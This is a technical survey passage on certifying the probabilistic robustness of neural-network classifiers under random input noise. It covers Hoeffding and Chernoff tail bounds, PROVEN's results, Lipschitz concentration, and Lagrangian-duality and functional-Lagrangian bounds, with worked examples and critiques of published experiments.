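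The lines that give the best worst-case bound do not always give the best probability bound. Consider a network with 25 inputs and one hidden neuron, whose input is z = 1 + w·(x − μ) with equal weights. The noise is uniform, and r is such that z ranges from −1 to 3. Let the margin be ReLU(z) − 0.25. The output is unsafe when z < 0.25, which happens about 0.05% of the time. Fast-Lin's lower function, 0.75z − 0.25, is negative when z < 1/3, or about 0.18% of the time. CROWN's lower function, z − 0.25, is negative exactly when the margin is, so replacing the margin with it does not change the probability. Yet CROWN's worst-case bound is looser, because its lower function falls to −1.25 in the box, compared with −1 for Fast-Lin's and −0.25 for the true margin.

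### Hoeffding's inequality over the input coordinates

It remains to bound the probability that a weighted sum of random variables is negative. Let Wᵢ = Aᵢ(Xᵢ − μᵢ) be the contribution of the noise in coordinate i. These terms are independent, have mean zero and lie between −r|Aᵢ| and r|Aᵢ|. The lower function is negative when −ΣWᵢ > μ_L. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of the sum gives

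P(−ΣWᵢ > μ_L) ≤ exp(−tμ_L) · Πᵢ E[exp(−tWᵢ)].

Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor: a variable with mean zero on an interval of half-width b satisfies E[exp(tV)] ≤ exp(t²b²/2). The product is then at most exp(t²r²‖A‖²/2), where ‖A‖ is the Euclidean length of A. The best choice of t is μ_L/(r²‖A‖²), and for μ_L ≥ 0 it yields the certificate

P(g(X) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ_L² / (2r²‖A‖²)).

Hoeffding's inequality certifies a failure level ε if μ_L ≥ r‖A‖√(2 ln(1/ε)). For ε = 0.0001, the square root is 4.29. The worst-case proof requires μ_L ≥ r‖A‖₁. With 784 equal coefficients, ‖A‖₁ is 28 times ‖A‖, so Hoeffding's threshold on μ_L is about 6.5 times lower. If the margin depends equally on 18 pixels and on no others, ‖A‖₁ is only 4.24 times ‖A‖. The worst-case threshold is then slightly lower than Hoeffding's, and the worst-case proof also gives a stronger guarantee.

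Weng and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric around its mean and list non-symmetric noise as future work. Their proof uses symmetry only to swap the two tails of the sum. Hoeffding's inequality covers both tails, so zero-mean noise is enough.

The formula above requires independent noise, however, although a remark in Weng and colleagues' conference version suggests that the result extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric. Suppose that all 784 pixels in the linear example shift by the same random amount, uniform on [−r, r]. The weighted sum is symmetric and the margin is negative 46% of the time, but the formula would certify a probability of at most 6.9%, as the next calculation shows.

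### What Hoeffding's inequality discards

In the uniform version of the linear example, μ_L = 4σ‖w‖ and r = √3σ. The exponent is 16/6, so the certified failure level is e^(−2.67), or 6.9%, while the true value is 3.1 in 100,000. The linear function is exact here, so the gap comes entirely from the tail bound.

Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of each variable, so it must hold for every mean-zero distribution on [−r, r], including a fair coin flip between −r and r. The coin flip has variance r², three times that of the uniform distribution. If the noise came from coin flips with the same radius, the linear margin would be negative about 1% of the time, so no bound that uses only the range can go below that. The rest of the looseness, from 1% to 6.9%, comes from the exponential form of the bound.

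If the noise is known to be uniform, the Chernoff derivation can use the exact moment generating function, sinh(tb)/(tb), in place of Hoeffding's estimate, and is otherwise unchanged. Minimising over t numerically then gives a bound of 0.033% in the example. The inequality sinh(tb)/(tb) ≤ exp(t²b²/6) also gives a closed-form bound. It triples the exponent in the certificate, to 3μ_L²/(2r²‖A‖²), for any coefficients, and gives 0.034% in the same example. Both bounds are about eleven times the true value, instead of more than 2,000 times.

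The difference between coin and uniform noise also appears in real networks. Weng and colleagues sampled up to 300,000 noise vectors to try to make networks misclassify 100 images. On a small convolutional digit classifier with noise radius 0.25, uniform noise caused 25% of the images to be misclassified, compared with 72% for coin noise. A certificate that must cover both kinds of noise will therefore be loose for uniform noise.

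Weng and colleagues note that one can avoid tail inequalities by computing the distribution of g_L(X) directly, since the density of a sum of independent variables is the convolution of their densities. They recommend this when n is not large. However, each convolution is one-dimensional, and rounding every Wᵢ down to a grid keeps the result conservative, so even 784 convolutions are feasible.

### The search over r, and the results

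The linear functions depend on r because a larger box widens the ranges [l, u] and loosens the lines, which generally lowers μ_L. Weng and colleagues use bisection to find the largest radius at a given ε. They choose a radius, recompute the linear functions, check the certificate and adjust the radius. This takes little more time than the worst-case search.

The table gives their preprint's radii for fully connected ReLU classifiers at 99.99% confidence (ε = 0.0001), each averaged over ten images. CIFAR is a collection of small colour photographs, each with 3,072 input coordinates. Pixel values span a range of 1 from black to white.

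| Network | Fast-Lin, worst case | Fast-Lin, 99.99% | Gain | CROWN, worst case | CROWN, 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | 0.0272 | 0.0439 | 61.4% | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.0213 | 0.0269 | 26.7% | 0.0224 | 0.0383 | 71.2% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0290 | 0.0357 | 23.0% | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0208 | 0.0225 | 8.2% | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47.1% |
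| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0080 | 0.0081 | 2.1% | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 | 1.6% | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 1.6% | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 10.6% |

The 2019 ICML version repeats these figures and expresses the gains as ratios, so 78.9% becomes 1.8×. It also adds convolutional networks, for which the ratio reaches 3.5× on a two-layer digit classifier with arctan activations. The ratio is 1.4× for the same architecture with ReLUs. The gain is less than 2% for a seven-layer network for TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

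The gains come from only ten images, but they are fairly stable. When Weng and colleagues repeated the calculation on 100 random selections of images, the average gain for the five-layer CIFAR network was about 18% instead of 15.8%. A more serious ambiguity is that both versions describe the noise as confined to the worst-case radius, where no failure can occur. The gains are meaningful only if the noise fills the larger certified box, as the formula assumes.

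The choice of linear bounds matters more than the probability calculation. On the four-layer digit classifier, PROVEN gains 2% with Fast-Lin and 34% with CROWN. Lowering the confidence hardly helps. For the five-layer CIFAR network, going from 99.99% to 5% increases the radius only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. At 5% confidence, μ_L is already close to zero. Once it reaches zero, symmetric noise makes the lower function negative about half the time, and no tail inequality can make the certificate hold. The Chernoff bound, though much better in the linear example, would therefore add almost nothing here.

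Weng and colleagues suggest that the gain shrinks with depth because the linear bounds become looser and the variance increases. The certified radius of 0.00264 is less than one of the 255 colour levels. When Weng and colleagues randomly attacked the same network, uniform noise of radius 0.02 caused misclassification of only 13% of the images. Anderson and Sojoudi's sampled bounds reach far larger radii on similar digit classifiers.

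### Gaussian noise and the box

Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ does not seem to require a concentration inequality, because the lower function is Gaussian, with mean μ_L and variance σ_L² = AΣAᵀ. The probability that it is negative is therefore Φ(−μ_L/σ_L), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This formula also holds for correlated noise, and in the linear example it gives the exact failure probability, 3.2 in 100,000.

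For a ReLU network, the Gaussian formula is not rigorous, because g_L ≤ g holds only inside the box and Gaussian noise can fall outside any box. Weng and colleagues use a three-sigma rule, limiting the standard deviation to a third of the radius to keep 99.7% of the density inside, but that figure applies to a single coordinate. The probability that all 784 coordinates stay inside is the 12% given earlier, and for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image it is 0.025%. Outside the box, the margin can be negative while g_L is positive, and the formula counts such inputs as safe. Even a box that contained 99.7% of the noise vectors would not support a certificate at 99.99%.

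The repair is to add the probability of leaving the box B. A failure requires either that X lies outside B or that g_L(X) is negative, so

p ≤ P(X ∉ B) + P(g_L(X) < 0).

To certify ε = 0.0001 with 784 pixels, we can allow half of ε for each term. The box then needs a half-width of 5.4σ instead of 3σ. With 3,072 coordinates, it needs about 5.7σ. The increase is modest because the normal density falls so fast that a slightly wider box offsets many more coordinates.

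For the two-layer ReLU convolutional network, the conference version reports an average Gaussian radius of 0.070, compared with 0.046 for the worst-case radius. A radius of 0.070 corresponds to σ = 0.023 under the three-sigma rule, but to about 0.013 with the repair. The worst-case box alone certifies only σ = 0.0086 when we also account for noise that falls outside it. PROVEN therefore still has an advantage of about 1.5×, although it certifies less noise than the three-sigma rule suggests.

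The description of this experiment is also ambiguous, because it sets σ to at most a third of the worst-case radius rather than the certified radius. If σ equals that limit, the certified box for the same network extends to 4.6σ, and the noise falls outside it 0.4% of the time, still about 36 times the permitted failure level. For the arctan network, the box extends to 16σ and contains practically all the noise. The reported radius of 0.20 is then the radius of the box, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.012. This matters for the headline results because the largest gains in Weng and colleagues' conference talk (5.4× for a standard network and 7× for an adversarially trained one) are both for Gaussian noise.

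The lines for a neuron are valid whenever its input stays within the assumed range, wherever X lies, so that range need not come from a box. Under independent Gaussian noise, the input of a first-layer neuron stays within 5.4 of its own standard deviations from its mean, except with a probability of about 7 in 100 million. Its range over a box of half-width 5.4σ can be 28 times as wide. One could therefore assume the narrower ranges and add up the probabilities of leaving them, one for each neuron instead of one for each pixel. Deeper layers would work the same way, since linear functions of X also bound the inputs of their neurons. PROVEN takes its ranges from worst-case verifiers, so it does not use this improvement.

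### Concentration through a Lipschitz constant

It is also possible to do without linear bounds and use only a limit on how fast the margin changes. The margin is L-Lipschitz if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Every ReLU network has such a constant. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the Gaussian Lipschitz inequality states that

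P(g(X) ≤ E[g(X)] − t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2L²σ²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or require the noise to stay inside a box. In the linear example, L = ‖w‖ and the mean margin is 4σ‖w‖, so the bound is e⁻⁸, or 0.034%, whether there are two pixels or 784.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) defines this behaviour formally. A distribution in d dimensions (d here is the number of input coordinates) satisfies κ-Lipschitz concentration if every bounded L-Lipschitz function has Gaussian-like tails around its mean, on a scale of κL/√d. A Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate has this property, with the same κ for every d. The paper gives no value for κ because a theorem about scaling doesn't require one, but a certificate needs a specific constant, such as the 2 in the inequality above.

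Lipschitz functions of uniform noise also concentrate. If Z is standard normal, then r(2Φ(Z) − 1) is uniform on [−r, r], and the slope of this function never exceeds r√(2/π), about 0.8r. The margin is therefore a Lipschitz function of independent standard normal variables, with constant about 0.8rL. In the linear example, this gives a bound of 1.5%, which is better than Hoeffding's 6.9% but worse than the Chernoff bound of 0.03%.

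None of this is yet a safety certificate, because the inequality limits deviations from the mean output, which is unknown. For a nonlinear network, the mean can be far from the output at the clean image. Consider the margin

g(x) = 4σL − L‖x − μ‖.

This margin is L-Lipschitz and equals 4σL at the clean image, like the linear margin. But the noise vector has length close to 28σ, so the margin is highly concentrated near −24σL, which is unsafe.

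To complete the certificate, we need a lower bound on E[g(X)]. The Lipschitz constant alone gives g(μ) − Lσ√n, which reintroduces the factor of 28 that concentration had removed. The previous example shows that no bound using only L and g(μ) can do much better. For bounded noise, μ_L is a lower bound on the mean margin, but it reintroduces the relaxation gap. We can also estimate the mean from random runs, but this adds a sampling risk δ.

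Couellan, in *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks*, instead studies deviations from the nominal output. He combines the Cramér–Chernoff method, the exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality, with estimates of how strongly the network's output varies near the training points. An earlier version for dense networks, *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, tests the resulting tail estimate on three public regression datasets. Anderson and Sojoudi object that such results do not immediately translate into a bound on misclassification. For the margin, the translation is simple in principle, because if g(μ) = m, a deviation smaller than m cannot make the output unsafe. The greater difficulty is that the network may vary more strongly away from the training points, so Couellan's results are estimates, not analytic bounds. He also uses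 them to regularise the network during training, where an estimate is enough.

A rigorous certificate needs a proven value of L, which is hard to obtain. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices gives a valid constant, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues found that robustness bounds based on such products are often close to zero for deep networks. Overestimating L weakens the certificate greatly because L is squared in the exponent, so a constant ten times too large turns e⁻⁸ into e^(−0.08), or 92%. Their Fast-Lip algorithm gives a tighter constant by bounding it only within a ball around the input, but the certificate must then include the probability of leaving the ball again.

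Mangal and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, require the Lipschitz property to hold only with high probability over pairs of nearby inputs from the real-world distribution. They propose to check this by combining importance sampling with abstract interpretation, which computes with whole sets of inputs. Their requirement is more realistic for a trained network, but a Lipschitz constant that meets only this requirement cannot be used in the Gaussian inequality, which assumes that the bound holds for every pair of inputs.

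## Upper bounds from Lagrangian duality

The analytic bounds so far enlarge the failure event to a simpler event, such as "X leaves the ellipsoid" or "the lower function is negative", and then bound its probability. Duality works with functions instead of events. Suppose that a function h satisfies h(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe input x and h(x) ≥ 0 for every other input. Then

p = P(g(X) < 0) ≤ E[h(X)].

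p is the expectation of the failure indicator, which equals 1 on unsafe inputs and 0 on safe ones. The function h is at least as large as this indicator everywhere, so the expectation of h is at least p.

Only the check that h dominates the indicator involves the network, and only the computation of E[h(X)] involves the distribution of X. For the Chebyshev ellipsoid, h is the squared distance from the mean divided by ρ², and duality is a systematic way to search for a better h.

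### Dominating functions for the linear example

The noise along w, measured in standard deviations, is Z = w·(X − μ)/(σ‖w‖). It has mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is unsafe when Z < −4.

If the noise is bounded, a straight line is enough to give an upper bound. In the uniform version, the margin cannot exceed u = 52.5σ‖w‖, so 1 − g(x)/u is at least 1 when the margin is negative and never falls below 0. The probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most the expectation of this function, which is 1 − 4/52.5, or 92%. This bound is poor, but no better one follows from the mean and range of the noise alone. With the same mean and range, the pixels could all move together, up by r in 7.6% of draws and down by just over σ/7 in the rest, which would make the output unsafe about 92% of the time.

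A quadratic does much better. For any c ≥ 0, the function

h = (Z − c)² / (4 + c)²

is a square, so it is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≤ −4. Its expectation is (1 + c²)/(4 + c)². With c = 0 this is Chebyshev's bound of 1/16. The minimum is at c = 1/4, where the expectation is 1/17, or 5.9%. This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound, also known as Cantelli's inequality. Vandenberghe (2002), in *Generalized Chebyshev Inequalities and Semidefinite Programming*, states it for a variable with mean zero and variance s², which stays below 1 with probability at least 1/(1 + s²). Here the variable is −Z/4, with variance 1/16.

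The exponential function exp(−t(Z + 4)) also dominates the indicator for every t > 0, and minimising its expectation over t gives Chernoff's bound.

| Dominating function | What its expectation requires | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 1 − g/u | Mean and range | none | 92% |
| Square centred at 0 | Mean and variance | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Square centred at 1/4 | Mean and variance | 5.9% | 5.9% |
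| Exponential, best t | Moment generating function | 0.034% | 0.033% |
| Failure indicator | Full distribution | 0.0032% | 0.0031% |

Of these bounds, only the one from the line depends on the number of pixels when the margin stays at four standard deviations. To certify ε = 0.05, the shifted square needs a margin of 4.4σ‖w‖, compared with 125σ‖w‖ for the Chebyshev ellipsoid in 784 dimensions.

### The worst distribution with a given mean and covariance

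The bound of 1/17 is the best possible given only the mean and covariance. Let Z be −4 with probability 1/17 and 1/4 with probability 16/17, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. A tiny shift makes the lower value unsafe, so the failure probability can come as close to 1/17 as we like. The quadratic equals the indicator at both values (1 at −4 and 0 at 1/4), so p = E[h(X)] for any distribution concentrated on them.

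Assuming the pixels are independent would barely improve the bound. Suppose each pixel independently drops by about 119σ once in 14,000 draws and is otherwise almost constant. Each pixel then has variance σ², and the linear margin is negative about 5.4% of the time. The exponential bound is much smaller because it excludes such rare, large jumps.

Finding the worst distribution is an optimisation problem whose variable is the distribution. The failure probability and the constraints, such as "the mean is μ", are linear in that variable. Lagrangian duality gives each constraint a multiplier, and these multipliers are the coefficients of h. Any h that dominates the indicator gives an upper bound on the worst-case probability (weak duality). Under suitable conditions, the smallest such bound equals the worst-case probability (strong duality). In *Semidefinite Programming and Multivariate Chebyshev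 Bounds*, Comanor, Vandenberghe and Boyd credit this 1964 result to Isii.

They make the search practical for safe sets that consist of the points where several quadratic functions q₁, …, qₘ are all negative. The program looks for a quadratic h and numbers τᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for every x and every i,

h(x) ≥ 0 and h(x) ≥ 1 + τᵢqᵢ(x).

Outside the safe set at least one qᵢ is nonnegative, so h is at least 1 there. Each condition is a matrix inequality that is linear in the unknowns, so a semidefinite program finds the best h. The dual program returns a worst-case distribution on finitely many points. In a two-dimensional example with five inequalities, the highest guaranteed probability of safety is 39.92%, and a distribution on six points attains it. *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor, 2007) gives a constructive proof that the bound is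 sharp.

A network's unsafe inputs form a union of pieces of many linear regions, and the bound is meant to avoid listing these pieces. The methods below therefore use the network's layers to check that h dominates the indicator.

### A dual bound for models with latent variables

Dvijotham and colleagues study models that are random by design. The decoder of such a model takes a conditioning input x, which the user supplies, and a latent vector z, which the model draws from a standard Gaussian. The specification is that, for every x in a given set,

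P(c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ε.

The margin is −(c·f + d), and a margin of zero counts as a failure here. This method's bound also covers a fixed image with Gaussian noise, because the first layer adds a linear function of z to a linear function of x, as Gaussian noise on x does. *Make Sure You're Unsure*, however, describes the method as unable to handle random inputs.

The derivation starts with a fixed z in some box. Existing worst-case methods convert this box and a box for x into a range for every neuron. Finding the largest value of c·f + d over all x then means maximising over the neurons' values, subject to the constraints that each layer follows from the one before. Duality replaces these constraints with a penalty equal to a multiplier times the violation. Each neuron can now take any value in its range independently of the others, so the problem splits into one small maximisation per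 neuron.

For a ReLU neuron with input v in [l, u], the task is to maximise ν·ReLU(v) − λv, where λ is the neuron's multiplier and ν is a weighted sum of multipliers from the next layer. This function is linear on each side of zero, so its maximum is at l, 0 or u. For example, if v ranges from −1 to 3 and ν = 1, then λ = 0.75 gives a maximum of 0.75, which proves that ReLU(v) ≤ 0.75v + 0.75. This is the upper line of Fast-Lin. With λ = 0.5, the maximum is 1.5, and the line 0.5v + 1.5 is looser but still valid. The multiplier λ is therefore the slope of a bounding line, and the maximum is its intercept.

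Since z enters only through the first linear step, the result is a linear function of z. For every x in the set and every z in the box,

c·f(x, z) + d ≤ ν₀·z − k,

where ν₀ and k depend on the multipliers. The failure probability is then at most

Φ(−k/‖ν₀‖) + P(z outside the box).

The second term is missing from PROVEN's Gaussian formula. The box need not be very wide to keep this term small when z has few coordinates. With ten coordinates, a half-width of 3.5 standard deviations keeps it below 0.5%.

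Dvijotham and colleagues minimise the whole expression by gradient descent over the multipliers and the ends of the box. A wider box reduces the second term but loosens the neurons' ranges, so the optimiser balances these effects. The optimiser also chooses the slopes to minimise the probability directly, whereas PROVEN takes them from a worst-case verifier.

The proof gives a stronger guarantee than the specification requires. The linear function bounds c·f + d for all x at once, so the same ε also bounds the probability that a single draw of z fails for at least one x in the set. This makes the bound looser when the set of conditioning inputs is wide, because different inputs may fail for different z.

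### Monotonicity, convexity and the reported experiment

If x stacks several inputs into one vector, the specification can compare a model's outputs at those inputs for the same z. For a model that should produce increasing functions, Dvijotham and colleagues require that f(x₁, z) ≥ f(x₂, z) with probability at most ε whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. No model can satisfy this condition as written, because the two outputs are equal when x₁ = x₂. Requiring a minimum distance between the inputs removes the problem. For convexity, they compare the average of two outputs with the output at the midpoint, but their inequality requires the average to be smaller, which is concavity. Reversing the sign of c corrects this.

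The paper's only experiment bounds individual predictions, although the abstract presents both properties as efficiently verified. The model is a neural process, which predicts an unknown function from a few of its points and uses z to represent the remaining uncertainty. It was trained on cumulative distribution functions, which always increase from 0 to 1. The decoder has three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. For each target interval of width 0.02, Dvijotham and colleagues compute an upper and a lower limit, and the prediction satisfies each limit with probability at least 99%.

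Both bounds increase along the curve, as expected for an increasing function. This doesn't prove that the function is monotonic, because it could still rise and fall between the two bounds. The experiment also doesn't include failure rates estimated by sampling, so it doesn't show how loose the bounds are.

### How much the nonconvexity matters

Anderson and Sojoudi object that the bounding function is nonconvex, so finding tight bounds requires nonconvex optimisation. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge this but report that gradient descent works efficiently in practice. The objection also concerns only tightness, because weak duality makes the bound valid for every choice of multipliers and every box. An optimiser that stops at a poor local minimum therefore still returns a valid certificate, though a looser one.

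For a fixed box, moreover, the best multipliers are not hard to find. To certify that the first term is at most some level η below one half, we need

q‖ν₀‖ − k ≤ 0, with q = Φ⁻¹(1 − η) > 0.

Here ν₀ is linear in the multipliers, and −k is a constant plus a sum of maxima of functions linear in the multipliers, which is convex. The left-hand side is therefore convex, so one can find the smallest feasible η by bisection, solving a convex problem at each step. The nonconvexity comes from optimising the box at the same time. If the box has the same half-width in every direction, one only has to search over that half-width.

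The global optimum of this problem can still be far from p. This relaxation gap remains even with the best multipliers because each neuron's term is maximised separately.

### One multiplier function per layer

*Make Sure You're Unsure* introduces the functional Lagrangian, which replaces these multiplier vectors with functions. The optimisation variables are probability distributions, with p₀ for the input and p₁, …, p_K for the activations at each layer. The constraints require each layer's distribution to be the one that the layer produces from the previous distribution. Each constraint must hold at every possible activation vector y, so it needs a multiplier λ(y) for every y, and these multipliers together form a function of y.

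The resulting bound has a short proof. Let X₀ be the input and X₁, …, X_K the successive layer outputs, and let c(X_K) be the quantity whose average we want to bound. For a failure probability, c is 1 on unsafe outputs and 0 on safe ones. For any functions λ₁, …, λ_K with finite averages,

E[c(X_K)] = E[λ₁(X₁)] + Σₖ E[λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(Xₖ)] + E[c(X_K) − λ_K(X_K)],

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. This is an identity, since every λ appears once with each sign. Now replace each bracket after the first term with its largest value over the range of activations at that layer. The right-hand side can only increase, so the result is an upper bound whatever the functions are.

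Each replacement is now a separate problem involving one layer. If the layer has random weights, as in a Bayesian network, λₖ₊₁(Xₖ₊₁) becomes its average over the weights, given Xₖ. If we know only that the input distribution belongs to some set, the first term becomes its maximum over that set. The looseness arises because we maximise over each layer's activations separately, even if no input produces all the maximising activations together.

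When the network has fixed weights, the bound also gives a dominating function h, where h(x) is λ₁ evaluated at the first layer's output, plus the sum of the later maxima. The functional Lagrangian thus checks domination one layer at a time.

The bound is exact when λ_K = c and each earlier λₖ(x) is the expected value of λₖ₊₁ at the next layer, given activation x. Every bracket then vanishes, leaving only the first term, which equals the quantity we want to bound. If that quantity is a failure probability, λₖ(x) is the probability that the rest of the network turns x into an unsafe output. Computing these multipliers is as hard as the original problem, so any practical method restricts the multipliers to a simpler family.

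### Linear and linear-exponential multipliers

With linear multipliers, the maximisation for a ReLU layer again splits into a separate problem for each neuron, with three candidate points to check. Random weights add no difficulty, because the average of a linear function depends only on the average weights. An appendix to the paper proves that, for networks with fixed weights, linear multipliers give the dual of the standard linear-programming relaxation. Quadratic multipliers, combined with a semidefinite relaxation of the maximisations, give the dual of a known semidefinite relaxation.

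The weakness of a linear λ₁ is that its average depends only on the mean of the input. A quadratic adds the covariance. To use the tails, the paper adds an exponential in the first layer:

λ₁(x) = α·x + exp(γ·x + κ).

Here x = Wx₀ + b is the output of the first linear step. Suppose that the noise in each pixel is independent and satisfies E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(t²s²/2) for every t, a condition known as sub-Gaussian with parameter s. The average of the exponential part is then at most

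exp(γ·(Wμ + b) + κ + s²‖Wᵀγ‖²/2).

(The paper's formula omits Wμ, which is correct only if the bias already includes it.) This is the same calculation as in Chernoff's bound, but the optimiser chooses γ together with the other multipliers.

The exponential makes the next maximisation harder, since γ·x links all the neurons of the layer. The paper separates them again by replacing the exponential with a tangent line. For every ζ > 0,

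exp(v) ≥ ζv + ζ − ζ ln ζ.

The exponential has a minus sign in this maximisation, so replacing it with something smaller cannot lower the maximum. Each ζ again gives a valid bound, and solving a convex program gives the best one.

The outer minimisation over multipliers can stop at any point and still give a valid bound, provided the inner maxima used in the final certificate are exact or overestimated. A solver that misses the true maximum of an inner problem returns a value that is too low, so the "upper bound" could lie below the quantity it is supposed to limit. Such errors do no harm during the search, because the inner solutions then only indicate how to change the multipliers.

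This matters most in the last layer of the paper's experiments, where c involves the softmax, which converts a classifier's scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The softmax minus a linear function can have several local maxima. During the search, the paper uses gradient ascent from a few starting points. For the final evaluation, it enumerates every case in which each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them. In each case, the candidates for the maximum are the roots of a polynomial. Ten classes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, which a cluster can check in milliseconds, but the number triples with each additional class.

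### What the experiments certify

In two of the three experiments, the network is random and an adversary chooses the input. One of these uses both dropout networks, which switch off random neurons on every run, and Bayesian networks, whose weights are random. The task is to use the network's low average softmax to recognise out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the training classes. AUC, the performance measure, is the probability that the detector ranks a random ordinary image above a random out-of-distribution one, and is 50% for guessing.

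The second experiment certifies the share of test images that a Bayesian digit classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. The table gives selected results from both experiments, with bound propagation as the baseline. The last column shows performance under actual attacks, so the true value lies between the last two columns.

| Task and network | Largest change per pixel | Baseline | Functional Lagrangian | Under attack |
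|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, digits against EMNIST characters, Bayesian | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| AUC, digits against EMNIST characters, dropout | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| AUC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy, MNIST, Bayesian, 1 layer, 512 neurons | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy, MNIST, Bayesian, 2 layers, 1,024 neurons | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

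The paper's most prominent result is the increase in certified AUC on the colour images from 0 to 29%. This is a real gain over a trivial bound, but random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a certified 29% does not show that the detector does better than chance. Only the Bayesian digit network has a certified AUC above 50%, and only at the two smaller of its three radii.

The gain in accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6% is more useful, since it closes about two thirds of the gap to the attack result. The computation took about nine minutes per image on a graphics processor, compared with 16 seconds for the baseline. The result also depends strongly on the neurons' ranges, and the same multipliers certify only 57.0% when the ranges are computed with cruder interval arithmetic.

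Both Bayesian results apply to a modified network. The functional Lagrangian requires every layer to have bounded activations, so the paper cuts off each weight's Gaussian distribution at three standard deviations. The network with 512 hidden neurons has about 400,000 weights in its first layer, and a typical draw from the original distribution would put about a thousand of them beyond the cut-off. The certificates therefore cover almost none of the original network's draws. Dvijotham and colleagues handle unbounded latent variables by adding the probability that they fall outside a bounded box, but with so many weights, the box would have to be considerably wider than three standard deviations to keep that probability small.

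These certificates concern the prediction averaged over the weights, for each perturbed image separately. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the probability that a single draw of the weights is safe for all perturbed inputs at once. This is a stricter criterion, since that probability is never larger than the lowest probability that a draw is safe for an individual input.

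The third experiment has a fixed network and random noise. It considers every noise distribution that stays within ±0.04 per pixel and is sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.1. For a convolutional digit classifier, bound propagation, which uses only the range, certifies an AUC of 5.4%. Linear multipliers, which add the mean, reach 5.6%. Linear-exponential multipliers reach 23.2%, but take about 16 minutes in total, compared with four for bound propagation. The exponential also made a large difference in the linear example, where the mean and range gave 92% and the exponential gave 0.03%.

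The method can probably do better than 23.2%. By Hoeffding's lemma, zero-mean noise within ±0.04 is sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.04. Using 0.04 instead of 0.1 would cover the same distributions and reduce the variance term in the exponent by a factor of 6.25.

None of these experiments certifies a failure probability, although a bound on a label's average softmax implies one. If the average is at most 0.1, the softmax exceeds 0.9 at most 11% of the time. The paper's linear multipliers after the first layer would be too weak to bound the failure probability of a margin directly. With a linear λ_K, the upper bound on the indicator is a straight line in the output. However good the earlier multipliers are, the bound on the failure probability therefore cannot fall below 1 − E[g(X)]/u, where u is the upper end of the margin's range. For a margin distributed as in the uniform example, this limit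 is again 92%. A useful certificate needs an exponential or a step at the output too. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid the problem by applying duality for each z separately and introducing probability only afterwards.

### Later dual and moment-based methods

Control theorists use dominating functions for systems that run over many steps. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) defines a stochastic barrier function B as one that is nonnegative everywhere, exceeds 1 on unsafe states, is at most α on initial states, and increases in expected value by at most β in one step from any safe state. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most α + βH. The increments of β play the same role as the layer-by-layer maxima in the functional Lagrangian, except that B is the same function at every step.

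*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) derives such a function as the dual of the problem of finding the worst distribution, and gives a condition under which the two problems have the same value. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies barrier functions to systems controlled by neural networks, and gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety.

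*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) combines Chebyshev-type duality with the quadratic ReLU constraints of Fazlyab and colleagues for a single pass through a network. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If the loss is minus the margin and its CVaR is at most zero, the failure probability is at most ε, because otherwise the worst fraction ε would consist entirely of failures, which have positive loss. The condition also limits how severe failures can be, since a few very negative margins raise the average loss. Kishida requires the condition to hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance.

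For a quadratic loss L, the worst-case CVaR is the smallest value of β + E[N(X)]/ε over all numbers β and quadratic functions N that satisfy the dual constraints, which require N to be at least 0 and at least L − β everywhere. If the worst-case CVaR is negative, then β is negative, and N/|β| is at least 1 on every unsafe input and has expectation below ε. Kishida's certificate thus contains a quadratic that dominates the failure indicator. In the linear example, it certifies exactly the Cantelli level of 1/17.

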